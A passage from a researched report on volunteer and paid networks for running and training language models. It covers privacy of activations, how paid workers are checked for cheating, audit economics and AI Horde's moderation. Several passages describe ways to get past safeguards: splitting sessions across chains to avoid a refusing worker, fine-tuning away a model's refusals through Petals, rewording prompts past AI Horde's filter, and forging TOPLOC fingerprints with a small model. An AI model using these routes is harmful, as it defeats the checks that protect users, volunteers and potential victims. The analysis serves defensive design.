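Mesh LLM encrypts the connections between machines, but a worker has to decrypt the activations before it can compute with them. Borzunov and colleagues warn that whoever hosts the first layers may be able to recover the user's text. This should be easy with open weights, because the input for each token comes from a public table (250,880 rows for BLOOM) and the host only has to find the matching row. The client also sends each new token of the answer back through the chain, so the host of the first layers could reconstruct almost the whole session.

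The last worker's owner can repeat the client's final calculation and see which tokens were likely at each point. Activations from the middle of the chain are harder to interpret, since each token's numbers already mix in information from the text before it, but they still reveal something about the text. In BloomBee, a small trained program uses the first worker's output to predict which draft tokens the full model will accept. It can discard 60% of them while keeping 96% of the acceptance rate. Chen and colleagues did not try to recover anyone's prompt. An owner in the middle could also download the remaining layers and finish the computation privately.

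Borzunov and colleagues advise users with sensitive data to choose workers they trust or set up a private swarm. The README that ecosyste.ms reproduces contains the same advice.

PlanetServe hides the sender instead. It encrypts each request, cuts it into four pieces, and sends them by separate routes through other users' machines. The worker can restore the request from any three pieces and read the prompt, but cannot easily tell who wrote it. An optional mode also hides the text by running the model inside a sealed area of the graphics card that the card's owner cannot inspect. This mode slowed responses by less than 1% in Fang and colleagues' tests, but it requires data-centre cards such as the H100, which few volunteers own.

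### What a dishonest worker can change

A worker can also return false activations, either to avoid the computation or to influence the answer. Petals lets the client and the next worker confirm that they received the same numbers, but that does not show that the numbers are right. Borzunov and colleagues propose test requests that look like ordinary ones, with a ban for workers that fail them. This is Sarmenta's spot-checking again, and it would be just as slow to catch a worker that cheats only occasionally. (Networks that pay strangers need stronger proof of which model a worker ran.)

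Another proposal is to send the same request through two separate chains and compare the results, which doubles the work. This method works better for Petals than a quorum does for finished text, because the client picks every token and can give both chains the same ones, then check that their activations match within a small tolerance. When someone in the Hacker News thread asked about privacy and false activations in Mesh LLM, i386 called them "very tough problems we don't have a good answer for yet" and recommended a private mesh with trusted members.

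### Why no worker can moderate reliably

The first worker's owner can read most of a session, but the software does not help that owner moderate it. The owner would have to turn the activations back into text and run a separate check for abuse. If the check found something and the worker refused to continue, the client would treat the refusal like a machine failure, banning the worker and replaying the session to any other worker that held the same layers.

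A user who expects to be refused can also keep the text away from strangers. Someone planning a fraud could follow the advice to use trusted workers for sensitive data, hosting the first few layers at home and sending only later activations to other people. Or they could run each part of the task in a new session through a different chain, so that no single owner sees the whole task. The operators of the project's chatbot site could have filtered requests there, but anyone could bypass the site by running the client.

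Petals also lets users fine-tune a model, or train it further for their own purposes. The client keeps the few weights that change, while the workers only run their fixed layers and return the numbers needed for training. Someone could in principle use this to train away a model's refusals. The workers' layers would stay the same, so the volunteers running them might never notice.

Borzunov and colleagues saw no direct harm in this, because people could already use the same models through commercial services or by offloading. That was a fair judgement of BLOOM in 2023. But their own results show that offloading was many times slower for conversation, and a commercial service can refuse requests or close an account, so neither is a full substitute for Petals. The argument weakens further as models become more capable.

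PlanetServe does give a committee of independent organisations, whose identities are known, shared power over workers. The committee tests workers and can mark one as untrusted for running a cheaper model than it promised. Its decisions need the agreement of more than two-thirds of its members. The committee also registers users, but the anonymous routing is designed to keep anyone from linking a request to its sender. A worker's owner who reads a criminal request could refuse it but couldn't report who sent it.

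## AI Horde: volunteers running whole jobs under common rules

In AI Horde, each volunteer's machine runs a complete model, and every request first passes through a central server that can refuse it. Petals has no such server, so a refusal by one of its workers has little effect. A programmer known as db0 started AI Horde in September 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images from text descriptions. He also ran a separate network for text and merged the two in February 2023. Haidra, a nonprofit association that db0 created, now operates and moderates the service, according to *This old subdomain is retired*, a notice from KoboldAI, the software community where the text network began. Anyone can use AI Horde for free, without an account.

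### From request to result

A request starts in a front end, the website, app or chat bot where the user types a prompt. AI Horde lists about 90 front ends and other tools, many of them by outside developers. The front end sends the prompt to the central server, which is the network's gateway. AI Horde's documentation sets out most of what follows:

1. The server checks that the settings are valid and runs the prompt through a filter for sexual content involving children. For a demanding job, such as a very large image, the user must also have enough kudos, the network's form of credit.
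2. The server splits the request into jobs, usually one per image or text, and puts them in a queue. Users with more kudos start nearer the front.
3. Each volunteer's machine contacts the server whenever it has room for more work. The server gives it a job that it has the right model and enough memory to run.
4. The worker loads the model and does the whole job. If the result is an image, the worker scans it for illegal content.
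5. The worker returns the result, and the front end collects it. If the worker fails or takes too long, the server gives the job to another one.
6. The server credits the worker's owner with kudos.

The worker receives the prompt but nothing that identifies the user. The worker always starts the connection, so volunteers do not have to open their computers to incoming traffic.

Unlike the scientists behind SETI@home, AI Horde's users are waiting for each answer. If a worker collects a 20-second job just after starting a three-minute one, the second user waits over three minutes, although another machine could have answered much sooner. Some workers therefore stop collecting jobs until a long one is nearly finished. They still collect the next job before the current one ends, because loading a model takes 3 to 20 seconds.

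Each job goes to only one worker, so the server has no second result to compare and looks for suspicious behaviour instead. The owner of a worker that produces images implausibly fast, or takes jobs and never returns them, receives suspicion points. If the owner gets enough points and the worker keeps misbehaving, the server may pause the worker and send it fake jobs. An owner who has run a worker for at least a week and earned a lot of kudos becomes "trusted" and, according to AI Horde's glossary, can no longer receive suspicion points. That is more lenient than BOINC, which keeps checking a few results even from machines with long records of good work.

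### Why kudos are not money

Every job has a value in kudos, and the worker's owner earns that amount whether or not the user had any kudos to spend. A standard image of 512 by 512 pixels is worth 10 kudos, as are 80 tokens from a text model with 2.7 billion weights. Larger models earn more, and if the reward is proportional to size, 80 tokens from a 13-billion-weight model earn about 48 kudos. Owners also receive a small amount for every ten minutes their machines are available.

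A user's kudos balance determines where a new job enters the queue. Anonymous users start with 0 kudos, and registered users always have at least 25. Each request uses up some of the balance, plus a small tax that the server destroys. Volunteers can spend the kudos they earn to get results from larger models than their own cards can run, or to have 50 images made at once on many machines. AI Horde's *Kudos* explains that most kudos go unspent and that most of the requests the network fulfils come from anonymous users.

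Users may give kudos away but may not sell them. In *What About Paid Services on Top of the AI Horde?*, db0 argued that a market in kudos would create such strong incentives to cheat that developers and moderators would spend all their time fighting scams. He was prepared to abolish transfers if people began selling kudos. The argument is persuasive for a network that runs each job only once, since a faked result would be worth money if kudos could be sold.

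Front ends, however, may charge their users. Db0 wrote that he could not control how other people's software used AI Horde, and relied on the queue to limit freeloading. A popular paid app that contributed no computing would run out of kudos, fall to the back of the queue and lose its customers to free alternatives.

Priority on AI Horde is not completely separate from money. AI Horde promises in *Our Mission* that money will never buy faster access, yet donors receive kudos as thanks, and in 2023 db0 offered his paying supporters monthly priority. The core developers offset these gifts with kudos that their own workers have earned, which keeps donations from inflating the supply. A donor still moves ahead of someone who gave nothing.

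### What the network has served

Volunteers' machines have produced over 170 million images and answered more than 250 million text requests since 2022. The network used to produce more images than texts, but now produces more texts. In March 2023, it averaged 356,378 images and 45,248 texts a day, according to db0's *State of the AI Horde* (2023). AI Horde now reports tens of thousands of images and hundreds of thousands of texts a day.

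Text output was already growing fast in early 2023. Volunteers' machines generated 112.8 million tokens in the month to late March, and 374 million in the month covered by db0's May report, *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update*. The second total is an average of about 140 tokens per second across the network.

The text models were small even for their time. In May 2023 the most popular was Pygmalion 6B, a role-play conversation model with 6 billion weights, which received 44.5% of requests. The other top-ten models whose names gave a size had between 2.7 and 13 billion weights. The average text was about 107 tokens long. Demand had grown after Google stopped people from running Pygmalion on its free cloud service, so part of AI Horde's appeal was that it accepted uses a commercial provider had turned away.

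The models available on AI Horde change as volunteers come and go, and volunteers with better hardware can offer larger ones. But AI Horde does not combine machines to run a single model, so it cannot serve a model larger than one volunteer can run alone.

The core developers keep a list of approved image models, including a digital fingerprint of each file, and only worker owners with special permission can offer a model that is not on it. A worker can offer a text model that is not on the text list, but its owner earns substantially fewer kudos for each request.

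### Filters against sexual images of children

Db0 made one content rule when the service began, with no exceptions: nobody may use it to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). His March 2023 blog post, *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion*, describes the main defences.

The server first compares each prompt with patterns of words that suggest such a request. If it finds a match, it normally rejects the prompt and temporarily blocks the user's network address. In January 2023 db0 also banned general words for young people from prompts to models designed for sexual images, because those models sometimes produced unacceptable pictures without an explicit request. Since March 2023, a front end can instead have the server remove the references to children from a short prompt and accept the altered version. AI Horde's *Latest news* describes this option as a way to help people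 who turn passages of generated text into pictures and trigger the filter by accident.

Some users kept rewording their requests to get past the filter, and db0 kept extending it. By then he had spent weeks of working hours on the problem, and he thought he couldn't keep up because the image model responded to far more phrasings of an idea than he could list.

He therefore added a check on the pictures themselves. Each worker runs CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a given word, to look for signs of childhood and of sexual content. AI Horde permits either alone, but if the scan finds both, the worker deletes the picture and returns a warning image. A suspicious prompt makes a borderline picture more likely to fail the scan. AI Horde also lists human review in its documentation, but doesn't explain who does it or how often.

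The prompt filter protects volunteers more than the image scan does. A prompt that the server rejects never reaches a volunteer, but the scan can act only after the volunteer's machine has made the picture. The scan also depends on the volunteer's cooperation, because it runs on their hardware in open-source software that they could alter.

Volunteers can add their own restrictions. They can refuse all sexual content, list words they will not accept in a prompt, or list words that switch on the censor for a particular image. As db0 explained in *NSFW filter is back!*, volunteers who accept sexual requests can use the last option to censor subjects they never want included. These lists apply only to the volunteer's own machine, so another machine may accept a request that one has refused.

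AI Horde also blocks many connections through a VPN, a service that hides a user's real network address. After a 2023 attack on the text workers, db0 limited untrusted users to three workers each and capped the number of workers per network address. Moderators can flag a user, which takes all of that user's workers out of service until a moderator removes the flag.

The last defence is a record of who asked for what. Under AI Horde's *Privacy Policy* (2024), the service may store users' network addresses and prompts, and may give personal data to the authorities when the law requires it or to help investigate suspected wrongdoing. Db0 remarked that the people testing his filter were doing so on a service that recorded their failed attempts. Most users have no account, so the network address is the main clue to their identity, but it identifies only an internet connection, which several people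 may share. The policy sets no fixed period for keeping the records.

### How well the filters work

Db0 reported that the image scan was fairly accurate in his own tests, with very few false alarms. Most of these involved anime, where adult women often look young. An early version also consistently censored nude pictures of pregnant women, because CLIP associated them with infants. He fixed this by having the scan also check for pregnancy and, when it detected one, require stronger evidence of a child.

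AI Horde has not published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so nobody outside the project can say how much abusive material gets through. False alarms are at least common enough that its FAQ includes a question about images censored even though the user asked for adult content. If the scan had wrongly blocked just one image in a thousand in March 2023, it would have blocked about 356 a day. The number of abusive images it missed is harder to estimate because it also depends on how many people were trying to make them.

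AI Horde does far less to prevent other kinds of misuse. Db0 wrote that it had "almost no filters, except for this one". The documentation describes an automatic scan only for image results. Volunteers who generate text can choose to install a community-made program that supports OpenAI's free moderation service. A request for a phishing email would probably succeed unless the owners of all the available workers had blocked the right words.

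### Volunteers' risk and the argument over censorship

Db0 did not claim to know whether generating such images for private use was illegal. The law was unsettled, and he chose the safe side. His main reason was the danger to the volunteers. If someone found pictures on their machines that were indistinguishable from real abuse, the volunteers could face serious trouble for something a stranger had requested. The same applied to the project's own servers, and db0 considered this a threat to the network's existence. He gave no example of a volunteer who had been prosecuted, but people who donate spare computing can hardly be expected to test the law themselves. (Volunteers who run servers for federated social networks face a similar problem with what their users post.)

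One reader objected in the comments, arguing that a fictional picture harms no child, that an unlimited supply of such pictures might destroy the market for real abuse material, and that banning one subject leads to banning others. The reader referred to statistics without citing any, and db0 called the benefits dubious.

The same reader made two narrower points that are harder to dismiss. The first was that the filter also blocks drawings that nobody could mistake for photographs, so it covers more than the legal risk db0 had described. The second was that if the filter is meant to protect volunteers, each of them could decide whether to switch it on. Db0 did not answer the first point directly, although another commenter noted that the legal status of such images was unknown and the penalties severe. Letting volunteers choose would not have worked, because a volunteer who accepted the risk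 would still send the finished picture through AI Horde's servers and expose the people who run them to legal risk too.

Db0 ended the exchange by pointing out that AI Horde is free software and that the reader could run an uncensored version. Ecosyste.ms' *AI-Horde* lists the code under an open licence. This is a fair answer to the charge of censorship, because dissenters can build their own network at their own risk. It also means that Haidra can keep abusive requests off its own service but cannot prevent them elsewhere. Another commenter observed that a fairly ordinary laptop can run Stable Diffusion, so someone refused by AI Horde may not need a network at all.

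A separate network can also be stricter than AI Horde. AI Power Grid runs one on the same software, but its *Use and Privacy Policy* prohibits sexually explicit content, which AI Horde permits.

### Who decides

Haidra is a registered nonprofit association in Luxembourg. Db0 created it after payment problems had complicated his open-source work, when he realised that the project had outgrown the AI Horde name, as he recounts in *The Birth of Haidra and the Join With Nivenly*. (Nivenly is an organisation that advises open-source projects on such matters.) Within the service, people hold different powers:

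| Role | Powers |
|---|---|
| Administrator | Appoints moderators and changes kudos balances |
| Moderator | Flags users and workers, grants special permissions, clears suspicion points |
| Trusted user | Runs workers through a VPN and no longer receives suspicion points |
| Customizer | Offers image models that are not on the approved list |
| Worker's owner | Chooses models and block lists, and can switch the worker off |

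Haidra promises to make decisions transparently, with input from volunteers, developers and users, but its mission statement does not mention a vote or any way for volunteers to overrule the people in charge. db0 decided on the CSAM rule himself and did not adopt the suggestion to let each volunteer opt out. This report therefore classes AI Horde as a volunteer network with some cooperative features, because many of its members both supply and use the computing but have no formal power over its rules.

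The mission statement describes the cluster as belonging to "no single entity", which is true of the machines. The same page calls Haidra's team stewards of "the centralised infrastructure", through which every request passes. Whoever runs that infrastructure can reject prompts, exclude users, change the rules or shut the service down. In the notation of Szeląg and colleagues, μ is high for ownership of the machines but 1 for authority over the gateway. Haidra is a central operator that uses volunteers' hardware, and the only power it fully shares with them is refusing jobs.

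This arrangement makes someone accountable. Outsiders can complain to Haidra, a registered association with a known address, and Luxembourg's data protection authority supervises its handling of personal data. When KoboldAI closed its old mirror of the service, it wanted to make clear that Haidra was responsible for hosting and moderation. Victims of misuse on Petals' public swarm have no comparable organisation to contact.

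It also leaves the network dependent on a few people. In the spring of 2023 the last maintainer of its image-generation library left, and db0 wrote that AI Horde had become almost a second full-time job. Later that year, in *AI Horde to receive NLNet grant!*, he reported falling donations, departing developers and slower progress. The grant, which began in October 2023, came from the Dutch foundation NLnet with money from the European Commission, according to NLnet's *AI Horde*. More than 100 people have since contributed to Haidra's software. If Haidra closed the server, volunteers could start another with the published code, but they would have to rebuild the accounts, the kudos balances and the record of whom the moderators had flagged.

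## The Open Inference Market and BeeNet: checking work done by paid strangers

AI Horde's founder kept kudos from becoming money because he expected a market in them to attract endless fraud. By contrast, BeeNet, a network that was live in October 2026, pays graphics card owners in credits for the text their machines generate. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) presents BeeNet as an early example of the Open Inference Market, its design for buying inference from strangers. Lin and Zhang expect the first jobs to use models that fit on a single consumer card, which is roughly the size AI Horde can serve.

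Payment gives a worker's owner a reason to cheat. The owner can save electricity by having the worker run an 8-billion-weight model instead of the 30-billion-weight one the customer ordered, stop early, or return copied text. Bitcoin also pays strangers for computing, but its puzzles take an enormous amount of work to solve and only a single step to check. There is no such shortcut for checking a language model's answer. The obvious way is to run the model again, which takes about as much computing as producing the answer did.

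### Substitution in paid services

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for this kind of cheating among unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Researchers use these resellers when the official service is too expensive or unavailable in their country, and the team found 17 of them in the code of 187 academic papers. The team tested 24 offerings from three popular resellers with LLMmap, a program that sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights.

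Test errors are unlikely to explain this. When Zhang and colleagues ran LLMmap on models they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the substitutions. But some of the eleven mismatches were not downgrades (one reseller's GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5), and three resellers are too few to estimate a rate for the whole market. The study shows that some sellers substitute models when customers cannot check, but it did not measure how often the owners of home machines would do so.

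A model could also pass the fingerprint test and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84% through Google's own service.

Customers are unlikely to detect subtler substitutions from the text alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers trained to distinguish a model's answers from those of a compressed copy, and they did no better than chance. A statistical comparison of many answers worked for some large models, but failed when the provider sent only 20% of requests to the compressed copy. Asking the model its name did not help, because a hidden instruction could usually make it claim to be another model.

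A network that serves open-weight models is in a stronger position than these customers because it can run the same model itself and require workers to submit evidence with each answer.

### Why honest machines disagree

As with BOINC's quorum, rounding can make two honest machines disagree, even when both always choose the most likely token. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

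The order in which a graphics card does its arithmetic depends on its design, its software and the number of requests it is handling. Different orders give slightly different results, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model produces. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one system answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the models, and the answers never matched exactly.

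A checker can keep these differences from accumulating by running the prompt and the worker's finished answer through the model together, instead of generating its own answer. At each position, it tests whether the model would have produced the worker's token given the text before it, so a disagreement at one position does not affect the next.

This kind of replay also takes less machine time than generation, because the machine can process the whole text in one pass, as it does a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput at three to five times that of generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) gives a figure of up to 100 times, in a report on a model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet using such checks. Busy servers already use each reading of the weights to serve many users, which probably explains part of the gap between the estimates.

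### What the worker can hand over as evidence

TOPLOC, a method from the company Prime Intellect, has the worker keep a small fingerprint of its calculation. Once every 32 tokens, the worker records the 128 largest numbers produced by the model's last layer, because rounding errors affect large values least (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, *TOPLOC*, 2025). It packs these values into 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space the layer's full output would need.

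The checker recalculates the same numbers and counts how many of the 128 differ in their exponent, which is roughly their size to the nearest power of two. The work fails if there are more than 38 mismatches or if the remaining digits differ by a large amount. Honest workers in the tests never had more than 28 mismatches, even with different cards and software. Running the wrong model produced at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to the prompt produced at least 67. TOPLOC therefore made no errors in these tests, although Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between a 16-bit model and its 8-bit version.

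It also has a loophole, because the fingerprint proves only that the large model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A cheat can have a small model write the answer, then run the large model once over the finished text to create a valid fingerprint. This takes far less compute than generating the answer with the large model.

DiFR closes the loophole by checking how the worker chose each token. A common way to choose is to add a random number to every candidate token's score and take the highest total. If the worker and the checker start from the same seed, they draw the same random numbers, and honest machines then agree on over 98% of tokens. For each token the checker calculates

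gap = (highest total) − (total for the worker's token)

The gap is zero when the worker and checker agree, small when rounding has changed the outcome of a near-tie, and tends to be larger when the worker has used a different model. The checker averages the gap over many tokens. The worker sends only the answer. A second version of DiFR compares compressed internal numbers, as TOPLOC does. It needs far fewer tokens but has the same loophole as TOPLOC.

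Without a shared seed, a customer can still test a worker by requesting the most likely token every time. But a dishonest worker could recognise such requests and run the right model only for them.

Paid checkers can cheat too, because if most workers are honest, a checker who approves everything without looking will usually be right. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the company Gradient and several universities, requires each checker to publish a cryptographic seal on its recalculated numbers before a random draw decides which numbers it must reveal. Requests for checks also look the same as ordinary jobs, so a machine cannot be careful only with the checks. The scheme still needs most of the network's checkers to be honest. Wang and colleagues put its overhead at about 1% of inference, but in their timings for a 7-billion-weight model, the checkers' pass took 33 milliseconds,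 or 2.6% of the 1,278 milliseconds taken by the original inference.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the worker would prove mathematically that it had done the right calculation, so nobody would need to replay the work. One such system, zkLLM, takes 986 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-weight model. Ong and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days to prove and another 18 days to verify.

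| Check | Worker's evidence | Result in the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 8 bytes per token | No errors on models with 8 to 70 billion weights |
| DiFR, answer only | None beyond the text | Detects four-bit weights within 300 tokens and subtler compression within 1,000 to 5,000 |
| DiFR, internal numbers | Often under 1 byte per token | Detects four-bit weights within 2 tokens |
| VeriLLM | Signed records of internal numbers | Catches over 99.8% of each of four kinds of planted cheating |

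Karvonen and colleagues tuned both versions of DiFR to flag no more than 1% of honest batches. The answer-only version sometimes missed the smallest changes when the worker and the checker had different hardware.

*WWW.Serve* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging workers by the quality of their answers. The network sends a small share of requests to two workers, and other members compare the results. The worker with the worse answer loses part of its deposit. This works without anyone knowing which model either worker ran, and it gives owners a reason to offer better models. However, if two honest workers run the same model, one of them still loses part of its deposit.

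### Making cheating unprofitable

Lin and Zhang's market checks only some answers. It holds the payment for each job for several days before the owner receives it, and a worker caught cheating loses all the payments still held, an arrangement they call "earnings as collateral". After the network logs a job's receipt, a public random number is published that determines whether an auditor will replay the job. The worker therefore cannot know in advance which jobs will be audited, and anyone can confirm afterwards that the operator audited the right ones.

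Suppose a worker considers cheating on one job. It would gain *g*, mostly in saved electricity. The draw selects the job with probability *p*, and the auditor recognises the cheating with probability *d*. The worker would then lose its waiting earnings *E* and any deposit *B*. Its expected loss is the product of these terms, so cheating does not pay if

*p* × *d* × (*B* + *E*) ≥ *g*

Suppose an established worker does *λ* jobs a day for *r* each, has no deposit, and waits *W* days for its money. Its waiting earnings are *λrW*. Lin and Zhang assume that cheating gains at most the full payment, so *g* = *r*. The condition becomes *p* ≥ 1/(*dλW*), so the number of audits per day, *pλ*, must be at least 1/(*dW*).

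With a detection rate of 0.9 and a seven-day wait, this comes to 1/6.3, or 0.16 audits a day. Doubling it for safety gives 0.32, or about one audit every three days. This rate doesn't depend on the number of jobs, because a busier worker has proportionally more to lose. A worker that does 2,000 jobs a day needs only one audit per 6,300 jobs.

A new worker has no pending earnings, so the network always audits its first job, then audits less often as its earnings build up. At 2,000 jobs a day, this takes a little over 20 replays in total. The required deposit is about a ninth of one payment, so people with no savings could join.

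The rule deters owners who want to make money, but it does not protect each customer. If an established worker with 2,000 jobs a day began to fake all of them, it would deliver an average of about 7,000 false answers over three and a half days before an audit caught it. The owner would lose twice what the cheating had gained, but the customers would still have the false answers.

The assumption about the gain can also fail. At BeeNet's published prices, an owner earns 5.6 US cents per million tokens. Lin and Zhang estimate that a 350-watt card generating 100 tokens per second uses 7.8 cents of electricity per million tokens, so faking the work would save more than the job pays. The safety factor of two would cover this case. A card that handles many requests at once reaches 1,600 tokens per second, and its electricity costs half a cent per million tokens.

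### Why false accusations decide whether the market works

An auditor will sometimes accuse an honest worker, which then loses a week's pay. Let *f* be the chance of this in an audit. The expected loss, as a share of the worker's income, is *pfE*/*r*. If honest owners will tolerate losing at most a share *ε*, and cheating gains a fraction *γ* of the payment, the audit rate has to satisfy two limits:

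*γr*/(*dE*) ≤ *p* ≤ *εr*/(*fE*)

The left side is the least auditing that deters cheats, and the right side is the most that honest owners will accept. Both contain *r*/*E*, which cancels out. A workable audit rate therefore exists only if

*f*/*d* ≤ *ε*/*γ*

A longer wait doesn't help, because it increases the threat to cheats and the harm each mistake does to honest workers by the same factor. The only remedy within the model is a more accurate auditor.

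If the tolerated loss is 1%, the gain equals the payment and the detection rate is 0.9, the false-flag rate must be no higher than 0.9%. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, an honest worker with 0.32 audits a day would lose a week's earnings about once every nine years. At 1%, this would happen about every ten months and cost the owner about 2% of their income. These figures leave out the time and reputation that a wrongly accused owner loses. Even at 0.1%, a network of 10,000 workers would falsely accuse about three of them a day, and would need an appeals process that could handle that many cases.

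The published checks come close to this standard but don't clearly meet it. Karvonen and colleagues used a 1% limit for DiFR, which is slightly above 0.9%. Their tests also pooled tokens from many answers, whereas an audit in Lin and Zhang's market covers one job, and a 100-token answer may contain too little evidence to reveal a compressed model. Ong and colleagues warn that a customer could search for prompts that make rounding errors unusually large. A competitor might use such prompts to get an honest worker accused.

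### When the same worker cheats again and again

Many paid networks ask workers for a deposit and take part of it after each offence. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) show in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* that a rule that deters a single act of cheating can fail to deter repeated cheating. Each penalty shrinks the deposit, so the next penalty is smaller, while the gain from cheating stays the same. If each penalty takes 20% of the remaining deposit, only 51% is left after three. If the first penalty was just large enough to deter cheating, the fourth is about half the size it needs to be.

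In a model based on the published parameters of three systems, constant cheating would raise a worker's profit by 5.4 to 8.2% at EigenAI, 2.6 to 3.9% at VeriLLM and 1.5 to 2.5% at Sertn. These figures are not based on observed fraud. With audits of 1% of jobs, penalties of 20% and a 95% chance that the worker stays from one day to the next, a deposit only 3.8% larger would remove the gain from constant cheating. But the extra deposit needed grows without limit as workers become more likely to stay.

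In simulations where the network took the whole deposit, every cheating strategy lost at least 84%. But an honest worker would also lose the whole deposit over a single false flag, so most networks take only part of it.

Lin and Zhang chose full forfeiture, so the shrinking-deposit problem does not apply directly to their market. That choice requires the strict limit on false flags. A worker caught cheating can return under a new name, but it starts with no waiting earnings and faces heavy auditing again. They acknowledge that nobody has done a full repeated-game analysis of their rule, and their proof assumes that auditors and workers do not collude.

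### Four powers, and BeeNet at the first stage

Lin and Zhang would at first let one operator run the gateway, keep the accounts, choose the auditors and hold the unpaid earnings. They would then transfer its powers in four stages.

| Stage | Power transferred | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owning the computing | Independent owners supply the graphics cards, and the operator answers for delivery and payment |
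| 2 | Writing history | Worker and gateway sign a receipt for every job, and outside monitors watch a public log of them |
| 3 | Judging work | Auditors outside the gateway check randomly drawn jobs, and workers can appeal |
| 4 | Releasing payment | Several operators honour the same receipts, verdicts and penalties |

For each stage, the operator should publish evidence, such as the share of jobs that independent owners handle or the auditors' false-flag rate.

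BeeNet is at the first stage. According to its documentation, which Lin and Zhang archived on 18 October 2026, BeeNet admits contributors, gives them 70% of the price of each job in internal credits, and holds their earnings for seven days. The worker and the gateway both sign the receipts, but the operator runs the replay audits. The operator therefore judges the workers while holding their unpaid earnings, a conflict of interest that only the later stages would remove. In the notation of Szeląg and colleagues, μ may be high for ownership of the machines but is 1 for judging and payment, because BeeNet is a central operator that buys computing from other people.

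Lin and Zhang could not verify how BeeNet works internally, but all 32 requests they sent it succeeded. Sixteen requests asked for the most likely token every time, and each of the two models tested gave the same answer, word for word, to all of its requests in this group. Two requests that chose tokens at random using the same seed also returned matching answers.

These results fit the idea that replay can judge work on identical hardware, but there are too few of them to estimate the false-flag rate well. Sixteen matches in a row would be quite possible even if honest machines disagreed 15% of the time. It would take about 330 matches in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.9%. Every response also carried the same label, for a cluster of RTX 4090 cards, so the test provides no evidence about independent owners' machines. The test also didn't include any cheating for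 the auditors to catch.

### Who can read the prompt

As on AI Horde, owners can read every prompt that their workers receive. An owner who ran the right model but sold the prompts would pass every check. Prompt theft also invalidates the calculation of what an owner gains by cheating, because a trade secret in a prompt may be worth far more than the payment for the job.

Lin and Zhang respond by dividing jobs into three tiers:

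- Public jobs go to outside workers, and only if the customer has agreed that strangers may read them.
- Sensitive jobs stay on machines that the customer trusts or that the operator runs itself.
- Confidential jobs would go to outside workers with secure hardware, once that technology is mature enough.

The public log contains only cryptographic digests of prompts and answers, but an auditor needs the original prompt to replay a job. The operator therefore keeps prompts under restricted access until the waiting period ends, then deletes them. BeeNet's documentation also describes sorting jobs by sensitivity.

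Secure hardware would keep prompts private by holding them in a sealed area of the chip, as in PlanetServe's optional mode. The chip can also sign a statement of which software and weights it has loaded, which would give the customer proof of the model. Cai and colleagues tested this on an H100 with an 8-billion-weight model. Total output fell by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request.

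Customers would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone would have to publish the correct digests of the software and weights for comparison. The VeriLLM paper by Wang and colleagues adds that attackers have extracted secrets from such sealed areas through side effects like memory timing. The RTX 4090, the only card named in BeeNet's responses, lacks the feature.

### Honest work on harmful requests

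All of these checks test which model ran and whether it ran properly. Like BOINC's quorum, they would accept a harmful answer that the worker had computed correctly. Verification has some safety value because it preserves whatever refusals the agreed model has. Zhang and colleagues found that the resellers' models were sometimes more willing than the official ones to answer harmful requests, and sometimes less. But if someone has trained the agreed model not to refuse, verification will preserve that behavior too.

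Auditors could look for abuse in the prompts they replay, but they would see only one job in 6,300 from a worker that does 2,000 a day. Tracing abuse later would be difficult, because the operator deletes the prompts and anyone can create a new signing key for free. Secure hardware would prevent the workers' owners from reading prompts, and so from refusing abusive ones.

Lin and Zhang draw on Ostrom's principles, but their monitors watch the workers, not the customers. The power to refuse a request is not among the four powers they plan to transfer. BeeNet's operator holds it for now because it runs the gateway. At the fourth stage there would be several operators, so a customer turned away by one could try another.

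## INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2: training over the internet

Petals, AI Horde and BeeNet run models that somebody else has already trained. Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, used other people's machines to train models. INTELLECT-1 (2024) was trained from scratch, and INTELLECT-2 (2025) was an attempt to improve an existing model. The main obstacle in both projects was the slow connections between the machines.

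Epoch AI based its estimate of 5,000 years for training a 671-billion-weight model over home connections on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million. Each participant has to send its own changes and receive the combined ones after every batch. At 32 bits per weight and 60 megabits per second, one exchange takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8.3 days

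before counting any time for computing. To keep each exchange under ten minutes, the model could have no more than about 600 million weights.

Exchanging changes only once every 500 batches would cut the 5,000 years to about 11, and sending 8 bits per weight instead of 32 would cut that to under three. INTELLECT-1 used both methods, though with more frequent exchanges. (Neither helps with memory, because every participant still needs room for the whole model.)

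### From federated averaging to DiLoCo

The idea of training locally and communicating infrequently comes from federated learning. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues had each device train its own copy of a model on its own data, then averaged the copies. This method, federated averaging, needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than exchanging updates after every training step.

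Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it to language models at Google DeepMind. One round of DiLoCo works like this:

1. Every participant starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy on its own share of the data for *H* steps, without contacting the others.
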